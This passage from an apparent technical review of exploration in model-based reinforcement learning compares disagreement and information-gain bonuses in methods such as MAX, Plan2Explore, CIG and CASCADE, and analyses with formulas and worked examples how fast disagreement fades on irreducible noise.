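Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier work on these bonuses lacked formal analysis. They derive the expected information gain for an ensemble as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, keeping each member's predicted noise in the calculation instead of fixing it, and then examine what happens as data accumulate.

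Their first result is that information gain falls to zero as the number of observations grows. An agent that adds information gain to an outside reward as a bonus therefore ends up valuing states by the outside reward alone. The proof assumes that the next state is a function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. It also assumes that the agent's belief concentrates on the true dynamics as data accumulate, which requires, among other things, that the initial belief doesn't rule those dynamics out.

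A second result gives a rate for Gaussian processes, which maintain an explicit probability distribution over functions. If the dynamics have $d$ inputs and smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, how many times they can be differentiated), the gain shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$ after $n$ observations. With two inputs and $\alpha = 2$, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the gain takes eight times as much data; with eight inputs and the same smoothness, it takes 64 times as much. Neither result applies directly to an ensemble of neural networks, because nobody has shown that such an ensemble represents a probability distribution of the required kind.

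#### Constant and state-dependent noise

Caron and colleagues compare the expected information gain with the entropy of the ensemble's overall prediction, which includes the noise. In a simple curve-fitting task with constant noise, the two are high in the same places. When they make the middle of the curve noisier, the expected gain stays low there because the ensemble has plenty of data. The entropy peaks there anyway.

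The Gaussian formula explains this result. Entropy ranks places by $s + v$, and expected gain ranks them by $v/s$. Where the agent has already learned the mean, $v$ is close to zero and so is the gain, however large $s$ is. The variance of the members' means ranks places by $v$. It should also be close to zero in a noisy place that the agent knows well, but it can overvalue a noisy place that the agent is still learning about. Caron and colleagues show that entropy can mislead an agent, but their result is not evidence against the disagreement bonus.

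#### Experiments

They also tested these measures in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One version had constant noise. In the other, the noise was larger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As a random policy collected data, an ensemble's expected gain fell towards zero at a similar pace in both versions, while prediction error and entropy levelled off at higher values.

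They also gave an agent 1,000 steps to solve the task. The agent trained its policy on imagined trajectories up to 100 steps long. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded.

| Bonus | Constant noise | State-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 10 | 8 |

Information gain did better in both versions. Its lead was larger with state-dependent noise, as the theory predicts, but with 20 runs per cell, the difference between leads of ten and seven could easily be chance. The lead with constant noise is more surprising, because entropy and information gain should then rank states the same way. Caron and colleagues point out that errors in the learned models can distort entropy even when the true noise is constant.

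Planning mattered as much as the choice of bonus. With constant noise, agents that did not plan ahead and received a bonus only after acting scored no better than a random policy within the 1,000 steps, whichever bonus they used.

Another experiment tested whether an ensemble can adequately replace an exact belief. In a chain of 50 states with the main reward at the far end, planning agents based on Gaussian processes did only marginally better than one based on an ensemble. This is encouraging, but a chain is a very simple environment, and Gaussian processes require too much computation to serve as a reference in large ones. In a set of harder mazes, including two in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal, the agent that combined planning with an information-gain bonus did best. Planning without the bonus helped little in the simpler mazes, which suggests that the bonus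 itself contributed to the improvement.

### Guarantees for a whole exploration policy

A bonus that falls to zero with enough data is of little use if the agent never reaches the places where data are missing. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, address this with a method called OPAX, which plans whole trajectories. They show that the information gain $I$ from a path of $T$ steps, with $d$ features in each state, satisfies

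$$I \le \frac12 \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \ln\left(1 + \frac{v_j(x_t, a_t)}{s}\right).$$

This is the Gaussian formula summed over steps and features. It is an upper bound because different steps on a path can provide some of the same information (see the next section). If the right-hand side falls to zero, the agent has nothing left to learn on that path.

To maximise this sum, the agent has to predict where its actions will lead while it is still learning the dynamics. OPAX plans optimistically. For each step, it considers a range of plausible next states around the model's prediction and assumes the most informative outcome will happen. This requires a model with well-calibrated uncertainty, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie everywhere within a known multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty of its prediction.

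For Gaussian processes with certain common smoothness assumptions, Sukhija and colleagues prove that epistemic uncertainty converges to zero for every state and action the agent can reach within an episode. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a rich class of nonlinear systems. Their main analysis assumes constant Gaussian noise. They extend it to more general noise, including state-dependent noise, but the bound can then grow exponentially with episode length.

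The strongest guarantee again doesn't cover ensembles, although their uncertainty also shrank in a simulated pendulum test. In that test and on several control tasks, agents that sought uncertainty did better than a random policy. On a simulated robot arm with four blocks and a 58-dimensional state, OPAX at least matched the best alternative at picking up, throwing and flipping the blocks. But the experiments mostly compared ways of planning with essentially the same bonus, so they don't show whether $\ln(1 + v/s)$ leads to better exploration than $v$ alone.

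*MaxInfoRL* (2024) uses information gain as a bonus for agents that are also rewarded for a task. It adds the bonus to standard algorithms that learn a policy without planning in a model, and trains an ensemble of dynamics models only to compute the bonus. The resulting agents consistently outperformed their baselines, including on difficult tasks with camera images, but the ensemble required extra computation. The theoretical guarantees cover only bandits, problems in which a choice doesn't affect the options available later, so they don't apply to an agent that has to pass through familiar states to reach ones it can learn from.

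## How do MAX and Plan2Explore plan towards disagreement?

An agent that receives a bonus only for what it has already done must find something new by accident before it can learn to return to it. Shyam and colleagues call this reactive exploration. Prediction-error methods work this way, and so does the 2019 disagreement method when it trains its policy with PPO. In active exploration, the agent looks for novelty before it acts. It uses its dynamics models to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then follows the sequence for which the models disagree most.

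Reactive exploration also makes an agent slow to move on. Suppose an agent happens to enter an unfamiliar room and collects large bonuses there. Over many updates, its policy learns to return to the room. By then the models have trained on data from the room and the bonus has mostly gone, but the agent keeps going back until further updates change its policy. Shyam and colleagues call this over-commitment. Sekar and colleagues make a similar objection, that a reactive agent seeks out states that were new when it first saw them but no longer are.

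Planning is difficult because the agent has to predict how to reach states it knows little about, using models it is still training. MAX simulates the paths to these states with the ensemble itself, while Plan2Explore simulates them with a single world model and uses the ensemble only to calculate the exploration bonus.

### The imagined exploration problem in MAX

MAX turns exploration into a reinforcement learning problem that takes place entirely inside the ensemble:

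1. The imagined agent starts from the real agent's current state and has the same actions available.
2. At each imagined step, MAX picks one ensemble member at random and draws the next state from that member's prediction.
3. The reward for the step is the disagreement among all the members about that state and action.
4. A standard planning or reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward.
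5. The real agent follows this policy, the members train on the new data, and MAX sets up the problem again.

The ensemble therefore determines both the reward and the states the agent expects to reach. If one in three members predicts that a door will open, the agent gets through it in about a third of its imagined attempts.

MAX simplifies the calculation by drawing a new ensemble member at every step. The formula that Shyam and colleagues derive for the value of a policy instead uses one member for a whole path and then averages over the members. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose that one of two members predicts that pressing a button always moves the agent one place to the right, and the other predicts one place to the left. If each path follows a single member, ten presses take the agent ten places to the right on half of the paths. If MAX draws a new member for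 each press, the agent ends up there on only one path in 1,024, on average. The simplification is useful because it gives the imagined world one fixed rule for what happens next, as standard algorithms require.

### Disagreement between Gaussian predictions

MAX can calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence only when the number of states is finite. With continuous states, each member predicts a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, so MAX replaces the usual entropy with one that has a simple formula for mixtures of Gaussians, the Rényi entropy of order 2:

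$$H_2(p) = -\ln \int p(x)^2\, dx .$$

Squaring a mixture produces products of pairs of Gaussians, and the integral of each product has a simple formula. The reward is then the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which has the same form as before:

$$u = H_2\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{N}_i\Big] - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i H_2[\mathcal{N}_i].$$

For one feature, if all $N$ members predict the same noise variance $s$, this simplifies to

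$$u = -\ln\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{-(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2/4s}\right].$$

When the predicted means $\mu_i$ are all equal, every term in the sum is 1 and the reward is zero. When they are very far apart, only the terms comparing a member with itself remain, and the reward reaches its maximum of $\ln N$. The exact information gain has the same two limits, and both measures are close to $v/2s$ when the variance of the means, $v$, is small compared with the noise. They differ slightly in between. For two members whose means are 2 apart, with $s = 1$, the Jensen–Rényi divergence is 0.38 nats and the exact gain is about 0.34.

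### How λ mutes the learned noise

The divergence also rewards disagreement about the size of the noise. Suppose two members predict the same mean, one with a variance of 0.0001 and the other with 0.0004. Both predictions are almost exact, but the divergence between them is 0.023 nats. It would stay the same if both variances were a million times smaller, because only their ratio matters. Shyam and colleagues warn that in a deterministic environment an agent could waste effort making such tiny variances match. They also warn that ignoring the variances could lead to poor exploration in a noisy environment.

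Their compromise is a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which pulls each predicted variance $\Sigma_i$ towards a common upper bound $\Sigma_U$ before MAX calculates the reward:

$$\hat\Sigma_i = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma_U + \lambda\,\Sigma_i .$$

In MAX, $\lambda$ sets how much weight the members' predicted variances get, from none at $\lambda = 0$ to full weight at $\lambda = 1$. Shyam and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in all their continuous environments, so the adjusted variance gives 90% of the weight to the upper bound and 10% to the predicted variance.

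This largely removes the advantage of members that can learn how noisy each place is. In the earlier wheeled-robot example, the noise variance was 0.01 on a smooth floor and 0.9 on gravel. With an upper bound of 1, the adjusted values are 0.901 and 0.99, so a 90-fold difference shrinks to about 10%. The variance of the members' means was 0.04 on the floor and 0.09 on the gravel, which gives rewards of roughly 0.022 and 0.045. MAX would therefore send the robot to the less informative gravel, as the plain variance bonus does. With these settings, MAX's reward is close to the variance bonus with a ceiling.

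### Results for MAX

The first test of MAX used a chain of 50 states, in which the agent started near the left end and could choose "left" or "right". In about half of the states, chosen at random, the two actions were swapped, so the agent couldn't cross the chain by repeating one action. MAX used three models and planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many imagined action sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. It experienced every transition in about 15 episodes of 59 steps, while two comparison methods had covered only 40% of the transitions after 60 episodes.

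One of the two methods compared with MAX received a bonus the first time it made each transition, based on a perfect record of which transitions were new. It could therefore recognise novelty, but it didn't plan how to reach the transitions it had yet to try. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because both methods also pursued an external reward that MAX ignored, and MAX used more computation. MAX explored more slowly when the researchers made the leftmost state random.

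For continuous control, Shyam and colleagues used 32 models and retrained them and the policy from scratch every 25 steps to prevent over-commitment. In Ant Maze, where a simulated four-legged robot must get around a U-shaped maze, MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps. By then, the reactive methods had got only about halfway. One of them used the same Jensen–Rényi reward but learned only from real experience, so the result is good evidence that planning itself helped, although it comes from only eight runs.

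The MAX paper used Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to test whether the collected data were useful. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers trained policies for running and for flipping over inside the learned models. Random exploration was enough for running, but flipping required directed exploration, and the agents that planned did better than the reactive ones. In Ant Maze, no method produced models good enough to plan a task with, so the result there shows only that MAX explored more of the maze.

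### The world model in Plan2Explore

MAX worked with exact coordinates, such as joint angles and speeds. A colour image of $64 \times 64$ pixels contains 12,288 numbers, which makes predicting many steps ahead much harder. Plan2Explore solves this with a world model, a dynamics model that also compresses observations into an internal state called the latent state.

An encoder turns each image into 1,024 features. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, combines these features with the previous latent state and the last action to produce the new latent state. The world model also learns to predict the new latent state without the image, and training pulls this prediction towards the state computed with the image. A decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the latent state, which encourages the latent state to keep the important information. The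 agent can then predict one latent state after another without images, which researchers call training or planning "in imagination".

The ensemble has five small networks with two hidden layers each. Every network receives a latent state and an action, and predicts the 1,024 features of the next image. Sekar and colleagues also tried having the networks predict parts of the latent state, but the image features worked best, possibly because the larger output gave the networks more parameters. The bonus is the variance of the five predictions, multiplied by 10,000. The researchers found that this scaling improved performance in some environments. When the bonus is the only reward, multiplying it by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect how well neural networks learn from it.

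Exploration repeats four steps:

1. The world model trains on all the data so far.
2. The five ensemble members train on the same data.
3. The policy trains in imagination to maximise disagreement.
4. The agent follows the policy in the real environment and stores what it sees.

The third step uses Dreamer, an algorithm for learning behaviour inside a world model. Imagined paths start from the latent states of stored images, and the agent receives a bonus at every imagined step. A second network, the value function, estimates the remaining bonus, including any beyond the end of the imagined path. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the policy can learn how an early action affects disagreement many steps later.

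Plan2Explore plans further ahead, which Pathak and colleagues left to future work. If its world model predicts that a familiar corridor leads to an unexplored room, Plan2Explore rewards the first step down the corridor.

MAX draws ensemble members at random, which spreads its imagined paths over several possibilities. Plan2Explore relies on a single world model to predict where each action leads. Its ensemble scores each imagined state but doesn't affect where the path goes next. If the world model wrongly predicts that a corridor is a dead end, the agent may never discover that its ensemble would have disagreed about the room beyond it.

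### Results for Plan2Explore

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a hopper jump, in which it observed only camera images. The agent first explored for 3.5 million steps without any task reward. The researchers then provided a reward function for each task and trained a policy for it inside the world model, with no further practice in the environment. They call the performance of these policies zero-shot.

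On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Plan2Explore averaged 564, compared with 489 for an agent that sought prediction error and 342 for random exploration. Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout, averaged 695. Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average although it explored without knowing the task, and it scored higher than Dreamer on hopping, 433 to 337.

Plan2Explore had a higher average score than the prediction-error agent, but it did better on only 12 of the 20 tasks and worse on the other eight. About half of its lead came from a single task, swinging up a pendulum, on which it scored 793 and the prediction-error agent scored 57. Random exploration beat Plan2Explore on four tasks, including all three that involve spinning or turning an object with a finger. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

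In a second, "few-shot" test, the agents explored for 1 million steps and then practised the task for 150,000 steps, with access to its reward. This test covered eight of the tasks. The table shows the average scores on those eight tasks in both tests.

| Agent | Exploration reward | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | disagreement, planned many steps ahead | 637 | 644 |
| Curiosity | prediction error, learned inside the world model | 442 | 538 |
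| Retrospective disagreement | disagreement, planned one step ahead | 227 | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | disagreement | 172 | 210 |
| Random | none | 218 | 155 |
| Dreamer | task reward | 702 | 700 |

The most informative comparison is with retrospective disagreement, an agent that can plan only one step beyond its stored states. In the zero-shot test, it did barely better than random exploration and well below the curiosity agent, which used prediction error, a supposedly inferior reward, but could learn it inside the world model. On these tasks, planning seems to have mattered more than the choice between disagreement and prediction error, which is less surprising given that none of the tasks included a noisy TV.

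MAX's low scores are weak evidence about the original method, because Sekar and colleagues had to adapt it to images and build it on top of Dreamer. Their version did worse than random exploration in the zero-shot test, but that may be because the adaptation worked badly.

Another experiment tested whether exploration without a task produces a more general world model. It used the cheetah, a simulated runner with four tasks: running forward, running backward, and flipping in each direction. Dreamer collected data only while learning to run forward. Its world model worked well for running forward, but on the other three tasks it did about as badly as one trained on random data. An agent that has learned to run forward has little reason to try running backward, so its data contain few examples of it. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

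### Counting the same information twice

Because MAX adds up the disagreement along a path, the agent can collect the full bonus repeatedly for the same uncertain state. Plan2Explore has the same weakness. Shyam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in MAX. In the 50-state chain, their agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states when it could have visited many different ones.

The Gaussian formula from the previous section shows how large the error can be. When $v = s$, one observation provides about 0.35 nats, and ten observations of ten unrelated quantities provide 3.47 nats. But $n$ observations of the same quantity provide only

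$$\tfrac12 \ln\left(1 + \frac{n v}{s}\right),$$

which is 1.20 nats for $n = 10$. A simple sum gives 3.47 in both cases, so a planner has no reason to prefer the more varied path. If the repeated observations are closer together, it will even prefer the loop, because it can fit more of them into the same number of steps.

An agent that updates its plan or policy more often will carry out less of a redundant plan. In the chain, MAX retrained its models and replanned after every real step, so it could abandon a loop as soon as the disagreement fell.

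Joseph and colleagues address the problem with a method called conditional information gain (CIG). They start from the chain rule of information theory, by which the information from a whole path is the sum of what each step adds to the steps before it. Calculating this sum exactly is impractical for neural networks, so CIG uses the pattern of ensemble disagreement to estimate how much the information from different steps overlaps.

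For each imagined step $t$, let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between member $k$'s prediction and the ensemble's average prediction. With $M$ members, CIG compares every pair of steps on the path by calculating

$$K_{jt} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)} \cdot \delta_k^{(t)} .$$

When $j = t$, this is the ordinary disagreement bonus for that step. When $j$ and $t$ are different steps, it measures whether the members differ in the same way at both. If one member predicts that a box will slide further than average on each of two pushes, and another predicts that it will slide less far on both, the entry for that pair of pushes will be large. Seeing the result of the first push would probably settle much of the disagreement about the second.

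The entries form a table, or kernel, with one row and one column for each step. CIG adds a noise term $c = \sigma^2 d$ to each diagonal entry, where $\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance and $d$ is the number of features. The total reward for the path is the logarithm of the determinant of the result, $\tilde K$. A determinant measures volume, and a step that repeats an earlier pattern of disagreement adds very little volume. The total also splits exactly into a reward for each step,

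$$r_t = \ln\left(K_{tt} + c - \mathbf{k}^{\top} \tilde K_{<t}^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{k}$ contains the entries that link step $t$ to the earlier steps and $\tilde K_{<t}$ is the part of the kernel that covers those steps. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps already account for.

For example, suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and $c = 0.1$. If the members differ in unrelated ways at the two steps, nothing is subtracted, and the quantity inside the logarithm is 1.1 for both. If the second step exactly repeats the first, the quantity for the second step falls to $1.1 - 1/1.1 \approx 0.19$. Plan2Explore would reward both steps equally in either case.

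CIG deliberately departs from the exact calculation by using a dot product in the kernel. In the exact calculation with five members, there is nothing more to learn once one clear observation has identified the right member. With dot products, every step of a 15-step path counts separately, but the reward is no longer a strict bound on the information gain.

This compromise makes sense if the five members stand for a much larger range of possibilities. Suppose two members disagree about both the colour of a door and the friction of a floor. If these members were the only possibilities, learning the colour would identify the right one and so reveal the friction. CIG treats the two disagreements as separate, which is more sensible because colour and friction are usually unrelated.

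Joseph and colleagues report that CIG needs less than 1% more calculations than Plan2Explore, although training takes about 10% longer. One limitation is that CIG uses a single noise level for the entire environment, so it doesn't adjust when some places are noisier than others. The number of calculations needed for the determinant also grows with the cube of the path's length, which is negligible for 15 imagined steps but could become a problem for hundreds.

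### Later agents that reuse the bonus

The same double counting can occur between agents. If a laboratory sends out ten robots, each with a policy trained to maximise disagreement, all ten may head for the same uncertain place. Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments*, studied this problem for agents that collect large batches of data and can't update their policies until a batch is complete. Their method, CASCADE, trains a group of explorers inside one world model. The objective for explorer $i$ is

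$$w \cdot \text{diversity}_i + (1-w) \cdot \text{disagreement}_i ,$$

where $w$ sets the balance between the two. The disagreement term is the sum of the ensemble's variance along the explorer's imagined path, much as in Plan2Explore. The diversity term is the average squared distance between the latent state at the end of that path and those at the end of the earlier explorers' paths. The first explorer can therefore go to the most uncertain place, while the second has a reason to go somewhere else.

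Choosing explorers one after another has some theoretical support. If each new explorer maximised the exact information gain given the earlier ones, the group would obtain at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the information obtained by the best possible group. This guarantee doesn't apply to the distance that CASCADE uses in practice. Unlike disagreement, that distance can also be large because two imagined paths may end in different states by chance.

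Xu and colleagues compared CASCADE with Plan2Explore and with a group of independently trained Plan2Explore agents. In MultiRoom, a grid world of connected rooms, CASCADE reached the goal almost twice as often as the baselines. In the simpler FourRooms, the independent group found the goal just as often as CASCADE, although CASCADE covered more of the grid. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, CASCADE unlocked 16 of 22 skills, the most of any method tested. With a simulated walker, the independent agents all behaved alike, while the CASCADE explorers moved in a range of ways. The policies trained on CASCADE's data were still far from optimal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from so few rounds of data collection.

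Disagreement also doesn't measure whether something is worth learning. A robot arm at a desk can find plenty of uncertainty by hitting the desk at different speeds without ever opening a drawer. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) adds a second reward for situations that people would probably find interesting. GPT-4 is shown pairs of images from the environment and picks the more interesting image in each pair. A network learns a reward from these choices, and the agent's world model learns to predict that reward, so the agent doesn't need to query GPT-4 while it explores.

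SENSEI then adds the two rewards. While the predicted interest of a state is below a threshold, disagreement has a low weight and the agent mainly looks for something more interesting. Once the predicted interest passes the threshold, the weight rises and the agent tries actions whose results it can't yet predict. In a dungeon game, for example, it might first walk to a key and then experiment with picking it up.

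The agent still needs disagreement because the interest reward doesn't fade, so an agent that followed interest alone could open the same drawer forever. Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI on a simulated desk and in two dungeon tasks from the game MiniHack, and report that it led to more interactions. The method still relies on Plan2Explore to collect the images that GPT-4 compares, using 1 million steps for the desk and 500,000 for the dungeons. GPT-4 can therefore only compare situations that an agent driven by disagreement has already come across.

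## Why should disagreement vanish on irreducible noise, and how fast?

An agent that plans towards disagreement can reach a noisy TV sooner than one that has to find it by accident, so planning is an advantage only if the bonus there fades. Pathak et al. and Sekar et al. both argue that the bonus does fade, because every ensemble member eventually learns to predict the mean outcome. Pathak et al. present this as an intuition and test it experimentally. Neither group calculates how many samples this takes, which depends on how strong the noise is.

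### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument assumes that:

1. The agent meets the same situation again and again, or meets others so similar that what the members learn about one applies to the rest.
2. The data about that situation keep growing.
3. Every member estimates the same fixed quantity, the mean outcome.
4. The training loss has a single minimum, and training reaches it.

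If all four conditions hold, the members' predictions converge to the mean and disagreement falls to zero. The prediction error stays high because each new outcome still differs from the mean.

The first premise includes similar situations because an agent with a camera rarely sees the same image twice. Pathak and colleagues expect neural networks to generalise, so members that agree about one view of a room should also agree about similar views.

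The third premise depends on the squared error, which is lowest on average when a member predicts the mean, however noisy the outcome is.

The fourth premise requires a single best prediction, but not a single best set of weights. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a formal version of the last step for models that predict probabilities. The proof assumes that one prediction rule has the lowest average loss, that the models can represent it, and that training approaches it from any random start. It also assumes that the disagreement measure is bounded, changes smoothly with the predictions, and equals zero when they are identical. Under these assumptions, expected disagreement falls to zero for an ensemble of any size. The proof does not require the agent to have learned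 everything it could, so the members may also come to agree while the agent is still ignorant, a problem discussed in a later section.

### One transition, repeated n times

The simplest case gives a rate in terms of the agent's visits, which the theorem doesn't. Suppose the agent takes the same action in the same state $n$ times and observes outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which vary around a fixed mean with variance $s$. Each ensemble member is a tabular model, which stores a separate prediction for every state and action, so here it has to learn just one number.

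Let $\bar y$ be the average of the observed outcomes and $\hat s = \frac1n \sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2$ their variance. A bootstrap member draws $n$ outcomes from this list with replacement, and its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average of its draws. Each draw has mean $\bar y$ and variance $\hat s$, and the draws are independent, so their average $m_i$ has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(m_i) = \frac{\hat s}{n} \approx \frac{s}{n}.$$

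The last step is approximate because the observed variance $\hat s$ is on average $(n-1)/n$ times the true variance. With five members, the expected bonus is $s/n$ if the program divides by $k-1$ and $0.8\,s/n$ if it divides by $k$. In practice, each member resamples the agent's whole dataset, so the number of copies of this transition also varies between members, but this makes little difference once $n$ is large.

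For a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, $s = 0.25$. The disagreement is about 0.0025 after 100 flips and 0.000025 after 10,000, while the squared error of the predictions stays close to 0.25. In general, a member's expected squared error on the next outcome is about

$$s + \frac{s}{n} + \frac{s}{n},$$

where the first term is the noise, the second is the error of the observed average and the third comes from the member's own resampling. Only the first term survives as $n$ grows, and it is the one that disagreement leaves out.

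The quantity $s/n$ is also the expected squared error of the observed average $\bar y$. Statisticians use it to measure how well a sample determines a mean. *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2026) describes it as the squared width of a confidence interval, up to a constant. In this simple case, bootstrap disagreement correctly measures what the agent doesn't know about the mean. It is larger in noisy places because the mean is harder to learn from noisy samples.

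### Members that share the same data

If every member trains on all $n$ outcomes instead of its own resample, every member's best prediction is $\bar y$. Tabular members trained to convergence then make identical predictions, so their disagreement is zero from the first visit on, however noisy the outcome.

The same cancellation occurs during training. Suppose two members see the same outcome $y$ and each moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it:

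$$m_i \leftarrow m_i + \eta\,(y - m_i).$$

Subtracting one member's update from the other's cancels the outcome $y$, so each shared update multiplies the gap between the members by $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, less than 1% of the gap remains after 50 shared updates.

Shyam and colleagues defended MAX by arguing that noise affects all the models in the same way. That is exactly true of these two members but not of bootstrap members, because each resample contains a different selection of the noise. The bootstrap makes disagreement a useful measure of uncertainty, but also makes it depend on the noise.

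Plan2Explore falls somewhere in between. Sekar and colleagues call its ensemble a bootstrap ensemble, but they attribute its disagreement to different starting weights and a different order of training data. Neither would affect a tabular model trained to convergence, but both can affect a neural network, so $s/n$ is only a rough guide to how the bonus should behave there.

### When the members have to generalise

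The rate also changes when a member has to fit many situations at once. Consider a linear model with $p$ adjustable weights, trained on $n$ transitions with constant noise variance $s$. The variance of its predictions due to noise in the data, averaged over the training inputs, is

$$\frac{p\,s}{n}.$$

A table is a special case with one weight per entry. Suppose an agent sees each of 1,000 noisy screens 10 times, with $s = 4$. A table has 1,000 weights fitted to 10,000 transitions, so the average is 0.4. If a linear model with 50 weights can represent all the means, the average is 0.02, because each observation helps estimate the means for many screens.

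No equally simple count of weights determines how fast disagreement shrinks in neural networks. Caron and colleagues' result for Gaussian processes, described earlier, suggests that learning a whole function can be much slower than learning a single mean. The number of visits needed for one repeated transition is therefore an optimistic estimate for an agent that never sees exactly the same transition twice.

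### A noisy screen and a quiet transition

Suppose the agent has observed a noisy screen with noise variance $s = 4$ 100 times and a quiet transition with $s = 0.01$ only 10 times. The expected information gain from the next observation is $\tfrac12\ln(1+v/s)$, where $v$ is the variance representing the agent's uncertainty about the mean. If $v = s/n$ after $n$ observations, the gain is $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/n)$.

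| | Noisy screen | Quiet transition |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance $s$ | 4 | 0.01 |
| Visits $n$ | 100 | 10 |
| Expected prediction error | 4.08 | 0.012 |
| Disagreement $s/n$ | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.005 | 0.048 |

Disagreement is 40 times higher for the screen than for the quiet transition, although another visit to the screen would provide only about a tenth as much information. The screen's bonus takes 4,000 visits to fall to 0.001, the level that the quiet transition's bonus reached after 10.

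Disagreement still improves on prediction error, which is about 340 times higher for the screen, but the improvement comes entirely from the extra visits. If both places had the same number of visits, the screen's bonus would be 400 times higher under either measure, because both measures are proportional to $s$ when $n$ is fixed.

The noise cancels out of the information gain, which depends only on the number of visits $n$ and is close to $1/(2n)$. In this case, an agent that seeks information gain behaves as if it were counting visits. Caron and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly interprets visit-count bonuses as the information gained by an agent that models how often it sees each observation.

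The two places can also look very different from the first visit. Suppose the agent starts with a Gaussian belief about each mean, with variance $v_0 = 1$. After $n$ visits, the variance is

$$v = \frac{s}{n + s/v_0}.$$

The variance starts at 1 in both places. After one visit, it falls to 0.8 for the screen and about 0.01 for the quiet transition. An agent that follows disagreement therefore goes back to the screen, where it learned less from its first visit.

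Converting disagreement into information gain requires an estimate of the noise, which ensemble members trained on squared error don't provide. In CIG, Joseph and colleagues estimate it by keeping a running average of the squared differences between the ensemble's average prediction and the observed outcome. But dividing both disagreements by the same estimate doesn't change their order, so the screen would still rank higher.

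### How noise affects where the agent goes

Suppose an agent can go anywhere at any time and always chooses the place with the highest disagreement. Each visit lowers the bonus there until another place has a higher one. Over time, the agent therefore keeps all the bonuses roughly equal. If $s_i/n_i = b$ for every place $i$, then

$$n_i = \frac{s_i}{b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{n_i}{N} = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j},$$

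where $N$ is the total number of visits. The agent visits each place in proportion to its noise variance. If the environment contains one screen with $s = 4$ and 99 quiet transitions with $s = 0.01$, the screen gets about 80% of the visits.

This allocation is optimal for a learner that has a fixed number of samples and must estimate several means equally well. *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem, using the example of a website that polls customers about new products. A product that divides opinion needs many more votes than one customers largely agree about. To minimise the largest expected squared error, the learner should sample each product in proportion to the variance of its votes.

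The learner doesn't know these variances in advance, so one of the algorithms in the paper repeatedly samples the option with the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\left(\hat s_i + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2 n_i}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is a small probability of error. Without the square root, this would be the bootstrap disagreement. The square root guards against an estimated variance that is too low by chance. If a fair coin lands heads on the first two flips, $\hat s$ is zero and every resample has the same average, so an agent that follows disagreement alone has no reason to flip it again.

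A real exploring agent also has to travel. Tarbouriech and Lazaric (2019), in *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a single measuring station that moves between polluted sites and spends more time where the measurements are noisier. They minimise the average squared error instead of the largest one. An agent that can move freely does this by minimising $\sum_i s_i/n_i$, so it visits each site in proportion to $\sqrt{s_i}$, the standard deviation of the noise there.

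The table compares the two strategies to visiting every place equally often, which an agent would choose if it equalised information gain. It uses the same 100 places and 10,000 visits in total.

| Strategy | Visits to the screen | Visits to each quiet transition | Largest squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise disagreement | 8,016 | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Minimise average error | 1,681 | 84 | 0.0024 | 0.00014 |
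| Equal visits | 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |

Equalising disagreement reduces the largest error 80-fold compared with equal visits, but leaves the average error unchanged. The average is $\sum_j s_j/N$ under both strategies for any values of $s_j$, because the better estimate of the screen exactly offsets the worse estimates of everything else.

### When extra visits to noisy places are worthwhile

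When an agent explores before it knows its task, its largest error matters. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues, 2020) studies how an agent can learn the dynamics of an environment with a finite number of states. If the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every state and action, it can later plan for any reward function, and the resulting policy will fall short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

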